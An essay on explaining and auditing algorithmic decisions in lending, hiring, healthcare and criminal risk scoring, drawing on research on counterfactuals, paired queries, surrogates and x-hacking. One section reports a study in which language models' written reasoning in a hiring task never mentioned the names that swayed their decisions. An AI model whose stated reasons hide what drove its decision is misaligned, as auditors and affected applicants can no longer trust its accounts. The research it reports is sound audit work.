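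A truthful company cannot prove its honesty with one explanation, though this does not mean that companies do lie. There is at least some evidence that explanations fall short in practice. Facebook gave its users a button that explained why they were seeing an advert, and researchers whom Le Merrer and Trédan cite found the explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading.

### Explanations from an interested party

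A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a bank and a loan applicant want different things. Engineers using an explanation method to find faults in their own model all want the most informative answer, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue would prefer an answer that she can't contest.

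Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason that an expert could look up. The model is a mathematical function, and there is no unique way to divide its output among its inputs. Each explanation method makes its own assumptions, and the methods disagree.

They demonstrated this by applying four established explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person. A version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first of the 12 inputs describing the person, while DiCE ranked the ninth as the most important. None of the methods had malfunctioned, so a company that tried all four could choose whichever answer suited it and describe its choice truthfully. The two lawful ways of picking reasons under America's Regulation B give lenders similar freedom to choose.

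When human experts explain themselves, people usually come to trust them over a long period, during which bad explanations get found out. A loan refusal is often the only exchange an applicant ever has with a bank, so the bank has little reason to protect its reputation with her.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that checking explanations is mostly wasted effort. At best, an examiner can confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision it describes, and an examiner able to do more would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. This supports auditing, but they also think that whether opaque models should be used depends on outsiders' ability to examine them, and in 2022 they regarded how to do that as an open research question. A society that refuses to give a decision-maker such as a bank any discretion would have to ban opaque models and require ones that people can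 read.

The disagreement between methods is a bigger problem for attribution scores than for counterfactuals. The bank can still choose which counterfactual to give, but each one is a definite claim that someone with access to the model could test.

### Asking language models for their reasons

Language models seem to offer a way around the problem because they can state their reasons in ordinary sentences before they decide. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared the reasons models gave in a hiring task with what actually influenced their decisions.

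Karvonen and Marks ran on models the résumé experiment that economists had used on employers. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several models that anyone can download. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

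The models showed almost no bias in a bare version of the task. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2% to 11%. With material from Meta's careers page, the three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

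The researchers then searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender in conditions where the decisions showed a clear bias, using keywords and another model, and found none. They also looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10% to 11%. On 63 résumés, the model's decision changed when the name did, but it never acknowledged this in its reasoning.

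Because only the name changed, the experiment could detect an influence missing from the stated reasons. Someone reading those reasons one at a time would have seen nothing wrong. A reader looking for prejudice might also have expected it to run in the opposite direction, because employers in the original Boston and Chicago study favoured white-sounding names.

The results are also a problem for auditors, because an audit that used only the bare version of the task would have passed these models. Karvonen and Marks concede that even their fuller version lacked detailed job descriptions and the later stages of real hiring. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Still, an employer can't conclude that race played no part just because a model's stated reasons don't mention it.

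### True reasons that don't help

An honest explanation can still mislead the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for American public housing with assets over the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either fact makes the family ineligible. A language model given the rules and the application explained that the assets were too high. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

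Arunkumar converted seven sets of rules into exact programs. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals. Because the programs were exact, Arunkumar could compute whether any change to the facts cited in an explanation would have reversed the decision.

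A refusal can have several separate reasons, each a set of facts that is enough on its own to cause it. Changing the facts an explanation cites can reverse the decision only if they include at least one fact from every reason. The family was refused because of both the assets and the home, each sufficient on its own, so an explanation that cites only the assets is not enough. Under the bank's invented points rule, extra income can make up for a late payment, but eligibility rules usually don't allow this. In six of the seven systems, citing a single reason was not enough for at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more separate reasons.

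The strongest commercial models explained these harder refusals fairly well. Between 92% and 99% of their explanations cited facts that could have reversed the decision, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. When a refusal had four or more separate reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the scores of all the downloadable models that had much room to improve.

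Checking whether an explanation's reasons were correct was a poor way to tell whether the explanation would help. When Arunkumar asked three language models to judge correctness, they gave high marks to 84–89% of explanations, and their marks predicted which ones would help only slightly better than chance. When Arunkumar instead asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model was nearly always right.

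This study measures whether advice could work, not whether a reason is sincere. Its test is also lenient, because an explanation passed if some change to the cited facts would have worked, even if the model never suggested that change. When 13 models wrote to the applicant directly, following the advice exactly as written worked for 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. The rates come from constructed cases, so they don't measure how often real families get bad advice.

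Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves and judging them by whether acting on them works. This is partly an argument for better explanations, which the commercial models' results suggest are achievable. But testing an explanation this way requires running the changed application through the rules, and the family can't do that.

### What an audit leaves out

An audit can show that a bank's model is accurate and treats groups alike, but it doesn't tell an applicant why the bank refused her. Gryz and Rojszczak concede this about their own proposal. A certified system may be statistically correct, but a person who expected a different outcome still won't know what made the difference.

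Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that an applicant can't contest her refusal with an aggregate audit finding, such as a "3% disparate impact", or with an explanation alone. An explanation gives her the organisation's reasons for the decision. Contestation, in Stewart's terms, means challenging whether the decision was correct, and for that she needs evidence. If a company tells her that her risk score was 0.73, she can't use this to check the calculation, compare herself with similar people or find out what a corrected record would have scored.

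Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Of these, 120 had reached an outcome. He counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Claimants with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases. Those without it succeeded in 1 of 11, a political victory in which California reversed mass lockouts by its benefits agency after a public outcry.

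The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Claimants who had evidence succeeded 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four claimants had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

The difference between these figures is much too stark to attribute to evidence alone. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants with strong cases are more likely to obtain documents. Stewart acknowledges this and claims only to show where challenges fail. The measure of access also partly reflects the strength of the case. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded "partial" access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. Claimants with better cases will find it easier to be specific. One person did all the coding,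 and the total for failures despite access is eight in one part of the paper and seven in another.

Evidence isn't always enough to win a case. Six claimants had full access to evidence about how online platforms' algorithms worked but lost because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Despite these weaknesses, the distinction between explaining a decision and contesting it is sound, and defenders of audits can use it in reply. Certification may give the applicant nothing she can use, but an audit that publishes comparisons can supply the evidence her letter lacks. In a case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, a US regulator looked at results across many applicants and showed that the hiring software filtered out people over 55, which an individual rejection letter would probably not have revealed. The company settled for $365,000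 in 2023.

An explanation gives an auditor something definite to test. If the bank tells the applicant that an income of $40,000 would have been enough, an auditor with access to the system can run her file again with that income. Most critics of the right to explanation want audits to work alongside it. Bordt and colleagues are the main exception, at least for explanations that a company generates after the decision.

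Stewart proposes letting a rejected applicant submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the same version of the model that rejected her, to see how the score changes. In his example, a 58-year-old called Maria scores 0.42 in a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. She still doesn't know how the model works, but she has grounds for an appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference.

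This would let the applicant see more rows of the table, which the bouncer's customer could not do. It would not tell her how often the system rejects older applicants in general. It also assumes that the model she tests behaves like the one that rejected her, but an employer could make the test version behave better. Stewart's safeguards against this include unannounced audits, in which a regulator would try variations that the company had not prepared for.

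## How does an audit turn test results into reasons?

An auditor who can query a bank's loan system gets a list of applications and the resulting decisions. To find reasons for those decisions, the auditor has to compare results, and different comparisons answer different questions. Approval rates show whether the bank refuses one group more often than another. Pairs of applications that differ in one field show whether that field ever affects the decision. A model fitted to imitate the system gives a rough account of which factors it weighs, and rescoring one applicant's file with a single fact changed can show whether that fact affected her result. The more ambitious methods require more assumptions, and querying the system cannot establish why the bank built it as it did.

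### Comparing groups

Suppose an auditor obtains the bank's decisions on 400 applicants from each of two groups. The bank approved 240 people in the first group (60%) and 208 in the second (52%). The gap is 8 percentage points, but another 800 applicants would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 400) ≈ 0.035

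A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 1 point to about 15. The bank therefore probably approves the second group less often, though the true difference could be trivial or very large. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from about −6 to 22, and the auditor couldn't rule out that the bank treats the groups equally.

American employment regulators use a different test, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. Here 52% is 87% of 60%, so the bank would pass, even though the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

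Neither calculation gives a reason for the gap. Suppose the bank approves 80% of people who have lived at their address for a long time and 40% of people who moved recently, whichever group they belong to. If half of the first group and 70% of the second moved recently, the groups' approval rates would be 60% and 52%. The same rates could also appear if the bank ignored addresses and marked down everyone in the second group.

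The auditor could tell these cases apart by comparing recent movers only with other recent movers. But this works only for facts in the records, and some other fact might always account for the gap. Even if the gap disappeared, somebody would still have to decide whether a recent move is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

### Changing one input

The auditor needs an experiment to find a cause. The simplest is a paired query, which applies the résumé experiment to software. The auditor submits two applications that differ in one entry and compares the decisions.

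Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job vacancies. They asked 14 language models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, and the two applications in a pair differed only in the name. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the decision changed with the name in 1,396 pairs. The white-sounding name got the invitation in 953 of them and the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference between the groups' invitation rates is therefore

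(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

Comparing only those rates would have shown a gap of about 2 points. Comparing the pairs shows that the result depended on the name in 5.8% of cases, nearly three times as many, and that many of these differences cancelled out in the averages. Another applicant's gain does not help someone who loses an interview because of her name. The newer models either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, or had no significant gap, but even the models without a significant gap gave different answers in at least 547 pairs.

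Some of those changes may be noise. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), another hiring audit, sent each of 210 résumés to four models 20 times, because a model's answers can vary between identical requests even at the setting meant to keep them consistent. Gao and colleagues used the same setting but treated each answer as fixed. Noise should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so they used McNemar's test, which compares the two counts:

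(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so noise can't account for GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white-sounding names. But the test doesn't identify which of the 1,396 pairs differed by chance. Before telling an applicant that she lost the interview because of her name, an auditor should send both versions of her file several times.

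Auditors can also use pairs to test facts that should affect a decision. *Can AI Judge You?* removed required skills from some résumés and added optional ones to others, on the principle that a candidate with every required qualification should at least reach the shortlist. An auditor could likewise delete a late payment from a loan application and check that the score goes up.

An audit's result can depend on what the auditor measures, particularly when software ranks people instead of accepting or refusing them. For *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates. They then made nine altered versions of each résumé, each adding a hint of one trait such as age, disability or place of residence. A language model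 may also change how qualified the candidate looks when it adds the trait, which spoils the comparison. The researchers therefore generated the neutral résumés first and instructed the model to leave the qualifications alone.

The auditors ranked the candidates for five jobs and applied nine measures of fairness. Changes in candidates' scores, and in who made the shortlist, stayed within tolerance for every trait. Results were borderline for the average change in rank and for a measure of how well the ranking put qualified people near the top. One borderline result was for the neutral résumés, which had no added trait. An auditor who applies nine measures to ten versions should expect a few borderline results.

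It is much easier to prove with pairs that an input matters than that it doesn't. Suppose that changing the applicant's sex would change the bank's decision in 1% of all possible pairs. A random pair has a 99% chance of showing no change, so the chance that *n* pairs all show no change is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. The auditor needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries, for a 95% chance of finding at least one decision that changes. If the decision would change in only one pair in 1,000, the auditor needs 2,995 pairs. An auditor who finds no changes can conclude that sex rarely affects the bank's decisions, but not that it never does.

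Changing an entry also shows only whether the system uses that entry directly. Under the invented scoring rule, changing an applicant's country of birth would never affect her score, so the test would miss the rule's effect on recent immigrants. An auditor who suspects such an effect has to vary the address history and find out separately which groups have short address histories.

### Getting explanations as well as decisions

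Testing random pairs is slow because each pair yields little information. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out in *XAudit* how much faster an auditor could work if the company returned an explanation with every decision.

One study examined feature sensitivity, meaning whether changing one input, with the others held fixed, ever changes the decision. In its set-up, the company keeps its model secret, but the auditor knows what type of model it is, and the two agree in advance on a type of explanation. The auditor sends a query, receives a decision and an explanation, and then either announces a verdict or sends another query. If the input never matters, the auditor must always answer "no". If it changes the decision in more than a chosen share of pairs of cases that differ only in that input, the auditor must answer "yes" with high probability. The study sets no guarantee for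 an input that matters in a smaller share of pairs.

The procedure works only for what Yadav and colleagues call a testable property, which must have the same value in any two models that give the same decision on every possible input. Feature sensitivity is testable because it depends entirely on the decisions. If two models agreed on every decision but differed in some property, an auditor could not tell them apart with queries alone.

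The best result is for linear classifiers, where one counterfactual explanation is enough to determine whether an input matters. These models multiply each input by a weight, add the results and a constant called the intercept, and decide according to whether the total is above or below zero. The bank's invented points rule works this way.

Take a model with three inputs, weights of 2, −2 and 1, and an intercept of −1. An applicant whose inputs are 2, 3 and 1 gets a score of

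(2 × 2) − (2 × 3) + (1 × 1) − 1 = −2

and the model turns her down. In *XAudit*, the counterfactual has to be the nearest set of inputs that would reverse the decision, measured in a straight line. The shortest route to a score of zero changes every input in proportion to its weight. To find how far to go, divide the shortfall by the sum of the squared weights:

2 / (2² + 2² + 1²) = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

Multiplying each weight by 2/9 gives changes of 0.44, −0.44 and 0.22. The inputs become 2.44, 2.56 and 1.22, which score exactly zero, and the counterfactual lies just beyond that point. The auditor never sees the weights, but can see that the third input had to change and so must affect the score. If the third weight had been zero, the changes would have been 0.75, −0.75 and 0.

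The auditor also learns the ratios between the weights, which the company may consider secret. Yadav and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods might protect them.

This shortcut requires the nearest counterfactual, which is rarely the one a bank would put in a letter. A bank might write, "An income of $40,000 would have been enough," which changes only income. An auditor who applied the same test to that counterfactual would wrongly conclude that late payments don't matter. The nearest counterfactual makes poor advice because it changes every factor that affects the decision by a small amount, and no applicant can have 0.44 fewer late payments.

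An audit may also find that an input counts even though it has very little effect in practice. Yadav and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the share of pairs that respond to an input is at most a constant times the size of its weight. An input with a tiny weight changes the decision only for people who were already very close to the decision boundary.

Other types of explanation save fewer queries. An anchor, for example, describes a region around the applicant in which the decision stays the same. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who earns less than $40,000, and the auditor asks about someone who earns $30,000. The bank could truthfully reply that it refuses everyone who earns between $10,000 and $30,000. An auditor who already knows that a higher income can only help learns nothing from this. In the worst case, anchors are no more useful than bare decisions, and the number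 of queries grows with the number of inputs. Anchors that weren't chosen to be unhelpful did better in experiments. On American census data, anchors let the auditor reach a lower error with less than half as many queries.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the path includes a question about sex, the auditor can stop. Otherwise the auditor changes one of the facts on the path, so that the tree follows a different branch, and tries again. In the worst case this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes (questions and end points). Yadav and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees, and the average was much lower. For a 1,030-node tree that predicted credit defaults, it took 54 queries on average to find that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing. For a 188-node tree that predicted income,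 the figures were 11 and 248. The procedure treats any question about sex as proof that sex matters, although a tree can contain a question whose answer doesn't affect the decision.

All these results assume that the company answers truthfully. An auditor can't detect a company that answers every query from a model other than the one it uses to make decisions, and checking the explanations themselves can take too many queries to be practical, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) showed in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*.

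### Imitating the system

Yadav and colleagues' auditor asks about one input at a time. An auditor who wants to know everything the bank weighs can instead collect many of its decisions and fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the system. The auditor can then read the surrogate's rules, or query it as often as necessary without the bank's help. Some auditors fit an imitation that is too complicated to read, then explain it with methods such as SHAP.

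When an audit trains a model to imitate a system, the reasons it finds explain the imitation, and the real system may have different ones. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by repeating an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news outlet The Markup. The journalists had collected pairs of products from Amazon's search results and trained a model to predict which of the two Amazon listed first. Rawal and colleagues trained that model again, along with four others, and compared how much each relied on its inputs, which included facts about the products and a column of random numbers that can't have influenced Amazon's rankings.

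| | Random forest, The Markup's settings | Random forest, default settings | Logistic regression | Regression that drops weak inputs | Regression that shrinks weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69% | 69% | 71% | 72% | 69% |
| Importance of: | | | | | |
| Amazon's own brand | 0.853 | 0.255 | 0.650 | 1.000 | 0.587 |
| Customer reviews | 0.055 | 0.246 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Sold by Amazon | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.245 |
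| Random numbers | 0.010 | 0.233 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.018 |

All five imitations treat Amazon's own brand as the most important factor. They agree on little else, although they predict the rankings about equally well. In the default random forest, customer reviews matter almost as much as the brand, and so do the random numbers. In two of the regressions, the second most important factor is whether Amazon itself sells the product. Part of the disagreement arises because forests and regressions measure importance in different ways, but the imitations also disagreed when Rawal and colleagues used SHAP to explain all of them.

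Rawal and colleagues conclude that a company could dispute such an audit by blaming its findings on the choice of surrogate model. That seems right for everything below the top row of importances. The finding about Amazon's brand is more reliable because all five surrogates produced it, and an auditor who uses surrogates should report what a range of them agree on. Each of the five also got about three in ten pairs wrong, so even their shared findings leave much of Amazon's ranking unexplained.

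The bank has a similar choice when it builds its real system. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model may refuse loans mainly because of income while an equally accurate one refuses them mainly because of credit history. A bank could train many models and keep the one whose reasons look best, a practice known as x-hacking. Its explanations would then be true of the model it uses, so an auditor who tested only that model would find nothing wrong with them.

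Woźnica and colleagues measure how much opportunity there is to pick a convenient explanation by choosing among models that perform nearly as well as the best one. They find the input that is among the most important in the largest share of these models, then subtract that share from 1. A value of 0.6 means that no input is among the most important in more than 40% of the models, which leaves plenty of choice. They tested AutoGluon and H2O, two popular tools that train many models automatically, on 28 datasets. H2O's near-best models differed more in which inputs mattered, so its users have more opportunity to pick a convenient explanation.

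Rawal and colleagues propose a method that works from past decisions instead of using an imitation of the decision system to generate new ones. It treats an input as important if knowing its value should change one's guess about the outcome. The method makes this guess by adding up a contribution from each known input, and its training hides inputs at random so that the total remains a reasonable guess whichever ones are missing. On the Amazon data, it also ranked Amazon's brand as the most important input and often ranked "sold by Amazon" second.

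Because this method needs only records, a company can't defeat it by treating an auditor's artificial test cases differently from real ones. Rawal and colleagues tested it on models designed to hide their use of race or gender in that way. In ten experiments, it ranked the hidden trait first in at least 89% of cases. SHAP and a similar method called LIME, which both depend on artificial cases, ranked it first in no more than 5% of cases in all but one experiment.

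The drawback is that an input can predict decisions without causing them. Renting a home might predict a bank's refusal only because tenants move more often. In one test, Rawal and colleagues explained a résumé filter partly in terms of candidates' race, gender and politics, which the filter had never received. They found these traits had negligible importance. A strong link would have been a pattern to investigate, like a gap in approval rates, but not yet a reason for anyone's rejection.

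### Rescoring one person's file

The refused applicant may care less about what the bank weighs in general than about whether her sex or origin changed her own result. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a way to check this for every decision a system makes. The auditor scores a candidate's file, resets sex, race and age to the values of the favoured group, and scores it again. The difference between the two scores is the shift:

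shift = original score − score after the reset

If the reset also moves the candidate across the pass mark, the method flags the decision for human review. This takes two queries per candidate. A separate linear model, fitted to the system's scores, then divides the effect between the traits.

Barach had no access to commercial hiring software, so he trained his own model on American census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for passing the screening. The reset changed 8% of the model's decisions on 14,653 people. In 0.9% of cases, the model had rejected someone who would have passed after the reset, and Barach calls these people harmed.

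A reviewer who read the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the harmed candidates. A reviewer who read the same number of decisions, but chose people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group, would find 6%. To find 80% of the harmed candidates, the first reviewer would have to read 34% of all decisions and the second 57%.

Barach also reports how well the size of the shift distinguishes decisions that changed from ones that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The size of the shift scored 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership. The comparison favors the method because Barach uses the same reset to determine which decisions changed and to measure the shift. The scores do show that someone's group membership is a weak predictor of whether it altered her result, but not that the method would find discrimination that somebody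 had established independently.

Barach's earlier version of the method flagged decisions in which protected traits made up a large share of all the attribution scores. Surprisingly, it scored 0.265, which is worse than guessing. When a candidate is far below the pass mark, sex may account for most of the small change in her score without bringing her close to passing. For someone just below the mark, a small effect can decide the outcome. The loan applicant's attribution scores had the same weakness.

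One of the harmed candidates scored 28.1, and her score rose to 66.3 after the reset. The linear model attributed 9.8 points of the difference to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to 21.5 points, but her score actually rose by about 38. The candidate would learn with some confidence that she lost the place because of the three traits together, but the breakdown between them is only approximate.

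The results also depend heavily on the choice of reset values. If 8% of decisions changed and only 0.9% harmed anyone, then in about 7% of cases the reset turned a pass into a rejection. That is odd, because the reset is supposed to give everyone the favoured group's traits. The most likely cause is age. Barach treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, as American discrimination law would, but older people in census data tend to earn more.

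The same problem would come up at the bank. Suppose an auditor treats years at an address as a proxy for recent immigration. The applicant has lived at hers for two years and scores 20. If the auditor changes this to the average applicant's four years, she scores 26 and the bank still refuses her. With six years, she scores 32 and gets the loan. Whether her address history changed the decision depends on which figure the auditor considers a fair comparison, and the auditor can't determine that from the model.

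The method also misses any proxy that the auditor doesn't list. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's pass rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below the four-fifths threshold. He attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which he had classed as merit but which are correlated with sex and race.

### Searching for unknown faults

All the methods so far need an auditor who already suspects something, such as a particular input or a list of protected traits. An auditor might also want to ask what, if anything, is wrong with a model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could answer that question by giving it models in which they had planted faults.

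They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models that predicted either death within six months or death and dependency combined. From each one they made three faulty copies, which gave them 24 faulty models and 8 clean ones. Each copy had one of these faults:

- the model underestimated the risk for a certain group, such as older patients with a particular symptom
- a known risk factor had the opposite of its real effect
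- the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age or blood pressure

The faults were large. The first kind would turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 27%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited every model three times. It could run calculations and request predictions, but it had no access to the models' internals and wasn't told which ones were faulty. Before the audits, Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its answers, and they had a program apply them.

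GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, GPT-6 Astra listed the planted fault first.

Across all its runs, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the audited models, and 60% failed, though they had expected about 10% to fail. In 63% of the failures, the audited model did behave roughly as described, but the effect was too small to pass, typically a jump that would move a 50% risk to about 54%. In 15% of all checkable reports, GPT-6 Astra described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the audited model at all. It even reported more problems per run on clean models (17) than on faulty ones (10).

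A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 faults, with no failed reports. Liu and Yang gave it a large advantage, because they knew which three kinds of fault to look for and supplied a list of established risk factors. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named those three kinds of fault. The study therefore doesn't show how well a language model finds faults that nobody has described to it, and finding such faults is the main reason for wanting an open search.

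GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model. On average, its surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. A program can check a formula with 128 terms, but a doctor or loan applicant can't understand it at a glance.

Liu and Yang also tested whether the models' patterns were true of patients. From the clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that doctors wouldn't expect. Only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of relationships picked at random. Similarly, an auditor can correctly report that the bank's model marks people down for some unusual fact without showing that such people are less likely to repay loans. To show that, the auditor needs data on whether borrowers repaid.

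For now, it makes sense to use a language model to suggest faults and an ordinary program to check each suggestion before a person reads it, as Liu and Yang recommend. Their evidence comes from one language model and one medical dataset, so the error rates could differ considerably for a lender's system.

### What queries can't establish

Suppose the bank trained its model to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment in the first year. It could instead have predicted whether the borrower would eventually default on the whole loan, or how much profit the loan would earn. The managers may have chosen missed payments because they already had the data, or because they knew that this target would screen out customers they didn't want.

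Either motive could have led to the same model, which would give the same answer to every query. Auditors therefore can't learn anything about the motive, however many applications they send, and it isn't a testable property by Yadav and colleagues' definition. Their method also can't check some facts that depend on how a company trained its model, such as whether the company has deleted somebody's data.

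An auditor can learn the motive only from the bank's documents and staff, but query results help the auditor decide what to ask. Paired queries would show that the invented rule counts one extra year at an address as much as $3,000 of extra income. The auditor could then ask who chose that ratio and what evidence they had for it.

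## What have audits of systems in use managed to explain?

Five audits published between 2016 and 2025 varied widely in how much they explained. One found that software used to pick American patients for extra care produced a racial gap because it predicted their medical bills instead of their illnesses. Another worked out which facts raised people's scores in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. Studies of a criminal risk score and of Uber's pay mostly found patterns rather than causes. New York's financial regulator got a bank to explain its decisions about individual customers, but the bank gave those explanations to the regulator. Very few of the people affected learned why a system had judged them as it did.

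### A health algorithm that predicted bills

An auditor who can only query the invented bank's model can't learn why the bank chose to predict missed payments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, knew from the start what the system they audited predicted, and that choice of target explained most of its faults.

American hospitals and insurers offer more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose candidates. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

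The researchers worked with the hospital and had no contact with the software's manufacturer until they had finished. They had the scores, the insurance data that went into them, the outcome the software was trained to predict, and medical records of how patients fared afterwards. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same risk score from software that was not given their race. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at any given score.

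Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score because the software scored patients by how much it predicted their care would cost, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

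Obermeyer and colleagues then tested this explanation by training three models of their own, identical except for the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was chronic illnesses. The choice of target must therefore have caused the difference.

The study's best-known figure, a simulated rise in Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different exercise. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This simulation used the illnesses patients later had, information no model has in advance, so a hospital that only changed the target should expect a smaller improvement.

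The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept working together, unpaid, on a better target for a future version.

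The audit explained much less about why Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest obstacles such as transport and time off work, distrust of doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients, but they draw these explanations from other research. They couldn't measure how much each contributed with their own data.

Doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

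### COMPAS, from the outside

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to the article, the developer revealed the basics of its formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. None of the COMPAS questions is about race.

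The journalists therefore worked from public records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court and jail records to see who was back under arrest within two years. These are the results for the Black and white defendants they could follow for that long:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
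|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated medium or high risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |

ProPublica based its case on the bottom row, which shows that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high rating. The developer, Equivant, defended itself with figures like those in the second row. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of bias and appeals to "predictive parity", meaning that a high rating is about equally reliable for both groups.

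Both sets of figures are right, and a little algebra connects them. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of its high ratings that prove correct, and *c* the share of its reoffenders who had a high rating. Then the share of harmless people who get a high rating is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

In this sample, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if *v* and *c* had been the same for both groups, the first term alone would have made the wrongly rated share about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones (72% against 52%). A score that makes mistakes can't equalise all of these measures when the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to decide which of them matters.

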